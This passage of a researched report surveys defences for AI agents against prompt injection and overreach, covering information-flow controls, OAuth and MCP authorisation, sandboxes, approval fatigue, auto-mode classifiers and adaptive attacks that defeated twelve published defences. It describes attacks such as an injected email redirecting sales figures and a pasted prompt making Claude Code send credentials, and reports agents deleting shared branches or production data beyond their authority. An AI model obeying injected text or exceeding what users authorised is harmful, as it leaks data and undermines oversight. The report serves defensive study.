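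Conflux could also handle the message from the colleague on leave without a special approval if the assistant opened only that message before sending the figures and the colleague had permission to take the same action. The message could then change who receives the figures, because the colleague had the necessary authority.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that, under five assumptions, no action goes ahead if someone who influenced it lacked permission. Every action must pass through the check, the software must apply the rule correctly, and it must check the permissions again immediately before the action. The set *D* must be known and not empty. The most demanding assumption is that the system has an accurate record of everyone who influenced the action. People often copy text into new documents, and if Ava does this with an attacker's text and the system lists only her as the author,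 *D* omits the attacker.

The proof also takes the organisation's permissions as given. If a company has given too many people permission to make payments, Conflux will enforce those permissions as they are. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have tested the design on simplified models of an agent and on AgentDojo tasks that only read data, but not yet on an agent that takes real actions.

*PACE* (October 2026) also keeps the decision outside the model. According to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, it combines limits on an agent's path through a task with checks on capabilities and effects.

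### Harms that remain when the rules work

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret from what an agent does, even if the agent never sends the secret. Suppose the user tells the agent to postpone an order with a supplier if the sales figures show a loss. The email postponing the order contains no figures, so it passes a check on its contents. But a supplier who knows about the instruction can infer the loss from receiving the email.

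Security researchers call this an implicit flow. FIDES doesn't prevent it, because its labels track the data in a message but not the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but found it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then make almost no calls with effects visible to outsiders. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two related leaks in their own system, one through an indirect dependency between values and the other through an error that an attacker could trigger.

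One yes-or-no decision reveals at most one bit of information, which may be harmless, but twenty independent decisions could distinguish about a million possible secrets. The risk is therefore greatest for agents that make many visible decisions based on the same secret.

Wrong labels are probably a more common danger, because every later check relies on them. All four designs treat the user's request as trusted, but users paste in text from websites and emails. If that text contains an injection, the agent receives it with the user's full authority. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. That default keeps an agent working when a label is missing, but the error goes unnoticed.

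One of Costa and colleagues' tests shows how hard it can be to choose a label. The user asked a banking agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw an unusually large payment and changed the password, which FIDES allowed because payment amounts were labeled as trusted. In a real bank, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so an outsider could influence that decision just by sending a large payment.

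Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection classifier has cleared it. That would let the agent do more, but it would bring back the weakness of filters. If the classifier missed 5% of attacks, the system would mark the documents containing them as trusted, and the trust policy would no longer stop the agent from obeying the injected instructions.

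None of these designs does much to prevent harm done through text alone. The email assistant summarizes messages that include the attacker's, so the attacker may have influenced the summary the user sees. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks from their goals, and Shi and colleagues did the same for Progent. A policy could require every word of an outgoing email to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of outside mail. Training the model to resist manipulation is more useful against these attacks.

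Altered text can lead to harmful actions later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email that asks the user's coworker to ignore a security alert. The assistant has only sent a permitted message to a permitted person, and the harm happens when the coworker ignores the alert.

An attacker may also find a harmful action that the rules allow. Shi and colleagues mention an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products. Progent doesn't block the purchase because the user asked for one.

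The user can cause a similar problem without any attacker. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) observe that guarantees like those of CaMeL and FIDES depend on specifications written in advance, and that an agent can stay within its permissions while acting against its purpose. For example, a company might let an agent read staff records so that it can schedule training. If a manager asks it to rank employees by how much sick leave they have taken, the request is trusted, and the manager may be allowed to read every record. The agent could comply without breaking a rule, unless the company had limited its access to the parts needed for scheduling.

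## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

Security staff limited what programs could reach long before language models existed, and many would treat an agent like any untrusted user. They would give it its own identity, narrow credentials that expire, and an isolated place to run. AWS likewise holds that agents bring new risks but that traditional security controls still apply in full.

AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use every permission it has. Since nobody can list an agent's calls in advance, AWS wants designers to start from the damage they could accept as well as the agent's intended job. In one of its examples, an agent that cleans up temporary files mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it, with no attacker involved. A developer's own account may have permission to delete both kinds of data, because the company relies on the developer's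 judgement. An agent that uses the account gets the same permission and can make thousands of calls in seconds.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from its "blast radius", the damage it could do. Better training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access.

### How an agent acts for a user

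An agent that works on a user's behalf usually gets access through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. An authorisation server checks who the user is and issues the access tokens. For the email assistant, the process goes like this:

1. The assistant opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. It requests a scope, which is a named permission such as "read mail", and specifies the mail server where it will use the token.
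2. The user signs in and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to produce a secret that it created in step 1, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
5. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The mail server checks that the token is genuine and current, that its scope covers the action, and that the authorisation server issued it for this mail server.

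In the last check, a server confirms that it is the token's audience, meaning the server that is supposed to accept it. If servers skip this check, someone who steals a token for one service may be able to use it at another.

Scopes are fairly coarse. A "send mail" scope usually covers every recipient, so the mail server would accept the assistant's request to send the sales figures to the attacker.

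A company can skip delegation and give its agent a shared service account, a single login that the program uses on behalf of all its users. Suppose a sales agent's account can read every region's figures, and an employee who is allowed to see only the northern figures asks for the southern ones. The database returns them because the agent's account has access. It could refuse only if the request also identified the employee. The agent is therefore a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

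Letting the agent log in as the employee would solve that problem but create another. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that the agent would then have all the employee's permissions for the whole session, and that the logs would no longer distinguish the two. AWS recommends giving the agent a separate identity and passing the employee's identity along as a signed claim, a statement that each service can verify. If *A* is the set of actions the agent may take and *U* is the set the employee may take, the services should allow only

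*A* ∩ *U*.

The northern employee then gets only the northern figures. A director with payroll access still can't get payroll data through the sales agent, because the agent has no permission to read it. When an agent runs on a schedule or responds to an alarm, there is no user, so *A* is the only limit.

Developers on AWS can narrow *A* for each tool. Before using a tool, the agent's code requests temporary credentials with a session policy attached, and those credentials allow only what both the policy and the agent's role permit. For example, if the policy is read-only, the credentials can't be used to delete files, even if the role allows it. The default roles in AgentCore were broader and also covered other agents' resources.

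Companies can't add such code to ready-made coding assistants. For these, AWS suggests separate agent roles whose maximum permissions the security team sets. AWS's own MCP servers also mark the requests they pass on, so a company can let a developer delete a database but refuse the same request from the developer's agent. The mark is missing if the agent bypasses the MCP server and calls AWS from a command line.

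Narrow permissions also tend to widen. AWS describes teams that respond to each "access denied" error by adding a permission, without asking whether the agent should have needed it. A yearly review designed for human accounts may come too late to catch this.

### Checking permissions when data is retrieved

Some developers use the system prompt to tell an agent to show each user only what that user may see. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, oppose this because a user can talk a model out of its instructions. They want the company's existing permission system to limit the query itself, so that forbidden records never enter the model's context.

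This matters most for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's context. An ordinary search engine returns links, and the server holding a document checks the user's permissions when they open it. RAG skips this check unless a developer adds it, because it puts the text straight into the context.

AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations* gives the example of Bob, who belongs to the sales team and to Project A and asks a company chatbot for the status of his project. A filter on document labels holds back Project B, which is marked highly confidential, but the search still returns passages about Projects A and C, and Bob has no right to see Project C. The application gets a list from the storage system of the folders Bob may read, which are those for sales and Project A. It then drops the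 Project C passage and gives the model only the one about Project A.

AWS gives two reasons why labels in the search index are not enough. The index synchronises with the original documents only periodically, so it can contain outdated permissions, and accurate filtering is hard for a user who belongs to hundreds of groups. AWS's solution can also be out of date, because the application may reuse Bob's list of folders until it fetches a new one or his token expires. Bob could therefore keep his access for a while after leaving Project A.

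A content filter could not replace this check. The passage about Project C is an ordinary status report, and it is a problem only because Bob is asking. AWS tells customers not to rely on guardrails for data security because guardrails don't take the user's identity into account.

Permission checks at retrieval do less against indirect injection. The email assistant's user is allowed to see the sales figures, so the figures would pass the check and the attacker's message could still redirect them. But the attacker could not use the assistant to get files that the user isn't allowed to open.

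### What MCP's authorisation covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies OAuth to the connection between an agent and its tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP server corresponds to the mail server in the steps above, and the MCP client to the assistant. If the client sends a request without a token, the server refuses it and points the client to the authorisation server. The client must name the MCP server as the audience when it requests a token, and the MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other audience.

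An MCP server often relies on another service, such as a calendar company's API. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass the client's token to that service. The server must obtain a separate token instead. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the other service might otherwise treat the token as already checked by the MCP server, and its logs could attribute the request to the wrong program.

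MCP lets a client start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. If a token's scopes don't cover a call, the server should refuse the call and list the scopes required. The client then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. This saves the user from repeated approvals, but permissions can accumulate over a long job and remain after the task that needed them is done. A client may also start with too many permissions, because it requests every scope the server advertises if the server doesn't specify which ones the first call needs. MCP's guidance is that servers should advertise only a minimal set, so least privilege depends on whether the server's developer follows it.

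The current version of the specification came out on 28 July 2026, when developers were downloading MCP's software libraries more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its main security change concerns mix-up attacks. One MCP client may use dozens of authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to trick the client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. The secret in step 4 doesn't prevent this, because the client would send it to the attacker along with the code.

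The client therefore has to record which authorisation server it is using before it sends the user there. When the response comes back, the client checks the `iss` field, which names the issuer. The client's next step also depends on whether the server has announced that it includes this field.

| Has the server announced that it names the issuer? | Does the response name an issuer? | What the client must do |
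|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare the name with its record and reject a mismatch |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare the name with its record and reject a mismatch |
| No | No | Proceed |

The check in the last row gives no protection when an honest authorisation server doesn't name itself, according to MCP's own guidance, and the final specification only recommends that servers do so. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), written by one of MCP's core maintainers, nonetheless describes the check as closing an entire class of mix-up attacks. The maintainers expect to require servers to name themselves in a later version.

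The July version also ties a client's registered credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, so a client has to register again if an MCP server moves to a different authorisation server. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the authorisation changes is a new idea. OAuth users have known about these problems for years, but agents bring more servers and organisations into each deployment.

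MCP also no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, creates its own identifier, and the model passes it back in later calls. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* warns that developers may not think of a cart identifier as a security risk. MCP forbids servers from treating possession of the identifier as proof of identity, but each server's developer has to write the code that enforces this. Unit 42 found a similar weakness in AgentCore's memory identifiers.

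The protocol leaves several larger decisions to implementers:

- Authorisation is optional, so an MCP server can accept requests without any token.
- A server that runs as a local program on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from that machine and doesn't use the OAuth process.
- The specification doesn't define what each scope permits. A developer could create one scope that covers everything, although MCP's guidance lists this as a mistake.
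- By default, each user approves each client for each server. An optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves that decision to the system employees already use to sign in, where an administrator can withdraw access for everyone at once.

Even a server that follows every rule will carry out an injected instruction that stays within the token's scope.

### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

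Tokens don't restrict an agent that can run code on a computer, because the code may read local files and open network connections directly. Developers run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their file access and outgoing traffic. Anthropic uses a different design for each of three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session, and none on the user's computer |
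| Claude Code | A sandbox on the developer's computer | It can read files but write only in the project's workspace, and has no network access by default |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user selected, and approved network addresses |

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every write, command and network connection. Adding a sandbox cut these requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. Cowork has a stricter boundary because it is meant for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. Its users can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Their passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a token that has limited permissions and works only for that session.

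A sandbox protects only against what runs inside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox for individual commands doesn't cover built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). To cover them, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox. Cowork's local MCP servers also run outside its virtual machine, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

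Anthropic has published two failures that show why it relies heavily on limiting what an agent can reach. In one, an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. That rate applies to one prompt, but the failure has a more general cause. The instructions came from the user, so a filter or a model trained to obey the user was unlikely to stop them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have worked.

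The second failure got past a limit on outgoing traffic. Cowork could contact only approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's API, which it needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that domain to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic added a proxy that passes a request to its API only if the request carries the virtual machine's own session token.

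In ForcedLeak, Salesforce's list included a domain that should no longer have been there. Every domain on Cowork's list was correct, but approving a domain also approved everything anyone could do through it. The email assistant has the same problem, because it must contact the mail server, which will deliver to any address.

Anthropic also found that its standard components, such as the virtual machine software, held up, while the list-checking proxy it had written itself failed. Isolation makes defenders' work harder, because a company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators have to rely on logs they collect afterwards, which Anthropic admits is no substitute for live monitoring.

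### Limiting which sites a browser agent may use

A browser agent is harder to confine because it may need to visit any site on the web and often works in a browser where the user is logged in to many accounts. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent can bypass this protection by reading a page on one site and typing what it found into another.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly a site's address. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. If the user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be in the first set and the grocer in the second. An attacker could plant an instruction on the recipe page to open the user's webmail, but that site is in neither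 set.

The design also hides from the model any parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as adverts. A separate check limits the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, because an invented address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

Chrome decides which sites a task needs with a gating function that isn't exposed to web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions. But when the agent tries to visit a new site, the function uses a model to judge whether the site is relevant, and that model can be wrong. Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Even the full design wouldn't stop an injection in a product review on the grocer's site from influencing what the agent puts in the basket.

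### Two rules for combining powers

A permission can be safe in one agent and dangerous in another, depending on what else the agent can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison advises users never to combine all three.

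The third power is easy to overlook because an agent with no email tool can still send data out by loading an image from an attacker's server, as in ForcedLeak, or by showing the user a link to click. MCP makes the combination more likely because users connect tools from different developers. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, but no developer can see what the others add.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

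- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work without supervision. Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, but Meta's third property also includes changing things. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete company records therefore breaks Meta's rule even if it can't send anything out.

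The email assistant has all three powers. It can read messages from strangers, access the mailbox and the sales figures, and send email. Removing any one of these powers would stop the attack, but the user would lose something different in each case.

| Power removed | How the assistant would work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads messages only from approved senders | Summaries of messages from new customers and other strangers |
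| Private data | It runs in a test account with no real mail or files | The whole task |
| External communication | It sends only to approved recipients, or drafts messages for the user to approve | Unattended email to anyone new, such as the deputy of a colleague on leave |

The third option is the most practical for this user. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such leaks similarly, by closing the route the data left through.

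Meta's rule applies to each session, so the user could also avoid most of the loss by splitting the request in two, much as Conflux's exposure planning does. One session would send the sales figures without opening the inbox, and the other would summarise the messages without being able to send data out. This works unless one task depends on the other.

Meta's rule is easier to apply than information-flow labels, but cruder. It treats all untrusted content alike, and a designer has to decide what counts as sensitive. It also permits some dangerous agents. Under the rule, an internal coding agent that reads only trusted sources may access and change production systems, so it could delete production data by mistake, as in AWS's example. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it prevents such errors.

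### Harm through permissions the agent needs

The main objection to relying on limits is that an agent can do harm with the permissions its job requires. An agent that pays invoices must be able to send money, and an attacker who fools it can use that ability. Even a narrow role and a perfect sandbox would not make the fraudulent payment look different from a legitimate one.

Practitioners reply that restricting what an agent can do limits the damage. An attacker with complete control of an agent that can make any payment from a company's bank account could empty the account. If the bank lets the agent pay only existing suppliers, and no more than £10,000 a day, the attacker could cost the company at most £10,000 a day and would need some connection to a supplier to profit from it.

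The usefulness of a limit depends on what it restricts. Expiring credentials work well against a thief who wants to return next week, but less well against an agent that can make many calls before they expire. AWS's sample code issues credentials that last an hour, which would allow 3.6 million calls at a thousand calls a second. A cap on the amount of money or the number of records therefore protects better than a short expiry time.

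For some jobs, even the smallest workable set of permissions is dangerous. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it says it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. A leak can also do all its damage in one permitted action, since nobody can take back the sales figures once the attacker has them. The company then has to accept that the agent could do serious damage, give it a smaller job, or check its actions before they take effect.

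## The case for checking each action before it runs

If an agent can do serious damage with permissions it needs, a company can have someone check each action that uses them before it runs. Suppose an agent that pays invoices receives one from a regular supplier for twice the usual amount. The supplier may have delivered twice as much, or a fraudster may have altered the invoice. A cap on payments would treat both cases the same, but an employee who knew about the order could tell which had happened.

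An employee or a second model could review each action before it runs. Unlike a content filter, this reviewer compares the proposed action with what the user asked for, and so could reject an email to an attacker's address even if the text looked like ordinary business.

Chrome's browser agent uses a model called the User Alignment Critic to check each planned action before it runs. According to Google, if the critic rejects an action, the agent stops or makes a new plan.

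### Why ask a person

The user often knows things that aren't in the agent's context. If a colleague on leave asks for figures to be sent to a deputy, the user may recognise the deputy's name. Asking the user to approve an action also means a company doesn't have to foresee every case, so CaMeL, Progent and Meta's Rule of Two all use it as a fallback.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have independently moved beyond a choice between approving and rejecting an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask the user to confirm an action, or can hand over control so that the user can change the details first. This lets the user correct the address on an email, for instance, without rejecting the whole action.

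### Approval fatigue

Human approval works only if people read the requests, and a coding agent can make hundreds in one session. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can have a second model review its requests to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of those requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

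Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many have also written rules that allow any Python program to run, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

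Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of failures and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

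Earlier research found the same weaknesses in other software. Few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and people tend to accept consent dialogs that look familiar. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that with agents, the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

Experienced users rely less on approving each action and more on interrupting the agent. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can stop an agent that has misunderstood a long task, but it can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as sending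 an email.

People may also review better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

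### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's main response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

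Claude Code handles each proposed action in this order, with a few exceptions:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a person's approval. It suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It allows actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

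The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's text. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

The classifier first makes a quick decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. It has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier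 should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. If there is nobody to ask, the agent keeps working without the blocked action.

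In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second step removes nearly all the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

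In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

Withholding tool results from the classifier can also hide evidence that an action is legitimate. Suppose the email assistant had a classifier like this one and proposed sending the figures to the deputy. The classifier would see an address the user had never mentioned, but not the colleague's message explaining it. It couldn't tell the deputy from the attacker, so it would have to block both or ask the user. Showing it the inbox would help it recognize the deputy, but would also expose it to the attacker's message.

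### People compared with the classifier

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

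The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and the testers would have caught few of those, since they blocked only six of the 116.

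Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore made people worse, but it can't fully explain their mistakes, because they approved most dangerous commands even near the start.

Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers had little to lose from a mistake in a test environment. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode was not doing this. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points to the 11% and wants more independent confirmation that it protects against prompt injection.

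People did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

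Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert. But much of the overreach was mild, and participants may have been happy with some of it. For example, 88% of participants who were asked to approve every action allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

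For another group, a model allowed eight of the required actions and referred the other ten actions to the participant. Those ten included all seven that went too far, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the seven. A reviewer that refers doubtful actions to a person therefore depends on that person's judgement, whereas auto mode normally blocks the action itself.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

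### What a model reviewer misses

One objection is that the reviewer is itself a model. Willison, quoted in Resilient Cyber, is unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature", and would rather limit what the agent can reach. Anthropic says the classifier's 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

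Outside tests give mixed evidence. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the test is mainly evidence that the models themselves resist injection. The Codex results are more informative about reviewers. Automatic review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

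Auto mode did much worse on vague instructions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. Their test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

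The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that an outside researcher made a small number of attempts to get past auto mode and succeeded in most of them. According to the researcher's paraphrase, Anthropic called auto mode a best-effort classifier and "not a security guarantee".

Even a reviewer with good judgement may lack the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file in the project. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports its effects to a model. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

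Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. Caper and the classifier both used the same OpenAI model, so the result doesn't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier model.

A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave their reviewer the full conversation but no report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, compared with 1% when it had the report.

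Caper can undo changes only inside its isolated copy, so it blocks outgoing network traffic during the trial run. This works for commands that change files, but a reviewer can't undo an email or a payment once the agent has sent it. The reviewer has to base its decision about those actions on the proposed call and whatever information it has about the user's request.

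## Do the defences hold against attackers who know them?

Most of the low attack success rates that developers report for their defences come from static tests, which measure how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. A real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. If a filter recognises all 1,000 injections in a benchmark, its measured attack success rate is 0%, but an attacker needs only one injection outside the benchmark that the filter misses.

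The list is usually not a fair sample of what attackers write, which makes the average less useful. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on injection attacks used automated optimisation, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates. Developers may also have trained their models on these templates. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) based their main comparison on older models because they suspect that many newer ones have already learned to resist AgentDojo's standard attack.

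An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the point in an agent's work at which it appears. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the same malicious text at three points in its work. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded 8.9% of the time at one point and 93.3% at another. A benchmark that tested only the point with the 8.9% rate would have made the agent look fairly safe.

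### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The 12 defences fell into four types. Prompting defences add wording to the context, for example by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filtering defences are the content filters described earlier. Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON flags the call as coming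 from injected text.

| Type | Defence | Designed to stop | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Injection | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Injection | 96% |
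| Filter | Protect AI | Injection | Above 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Injection | Above 90% |
| Filter | Google's Model Armor | Injection | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Injection | Every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Injection | 95% |

Some of these defences had done well in static tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2%. The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test them all on the same benchmarks.

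They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The participants beat every challenge. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The 100% figure required only one success by anybody, so it doesn't give the odds for a single attacker. The comparison does show that automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find.

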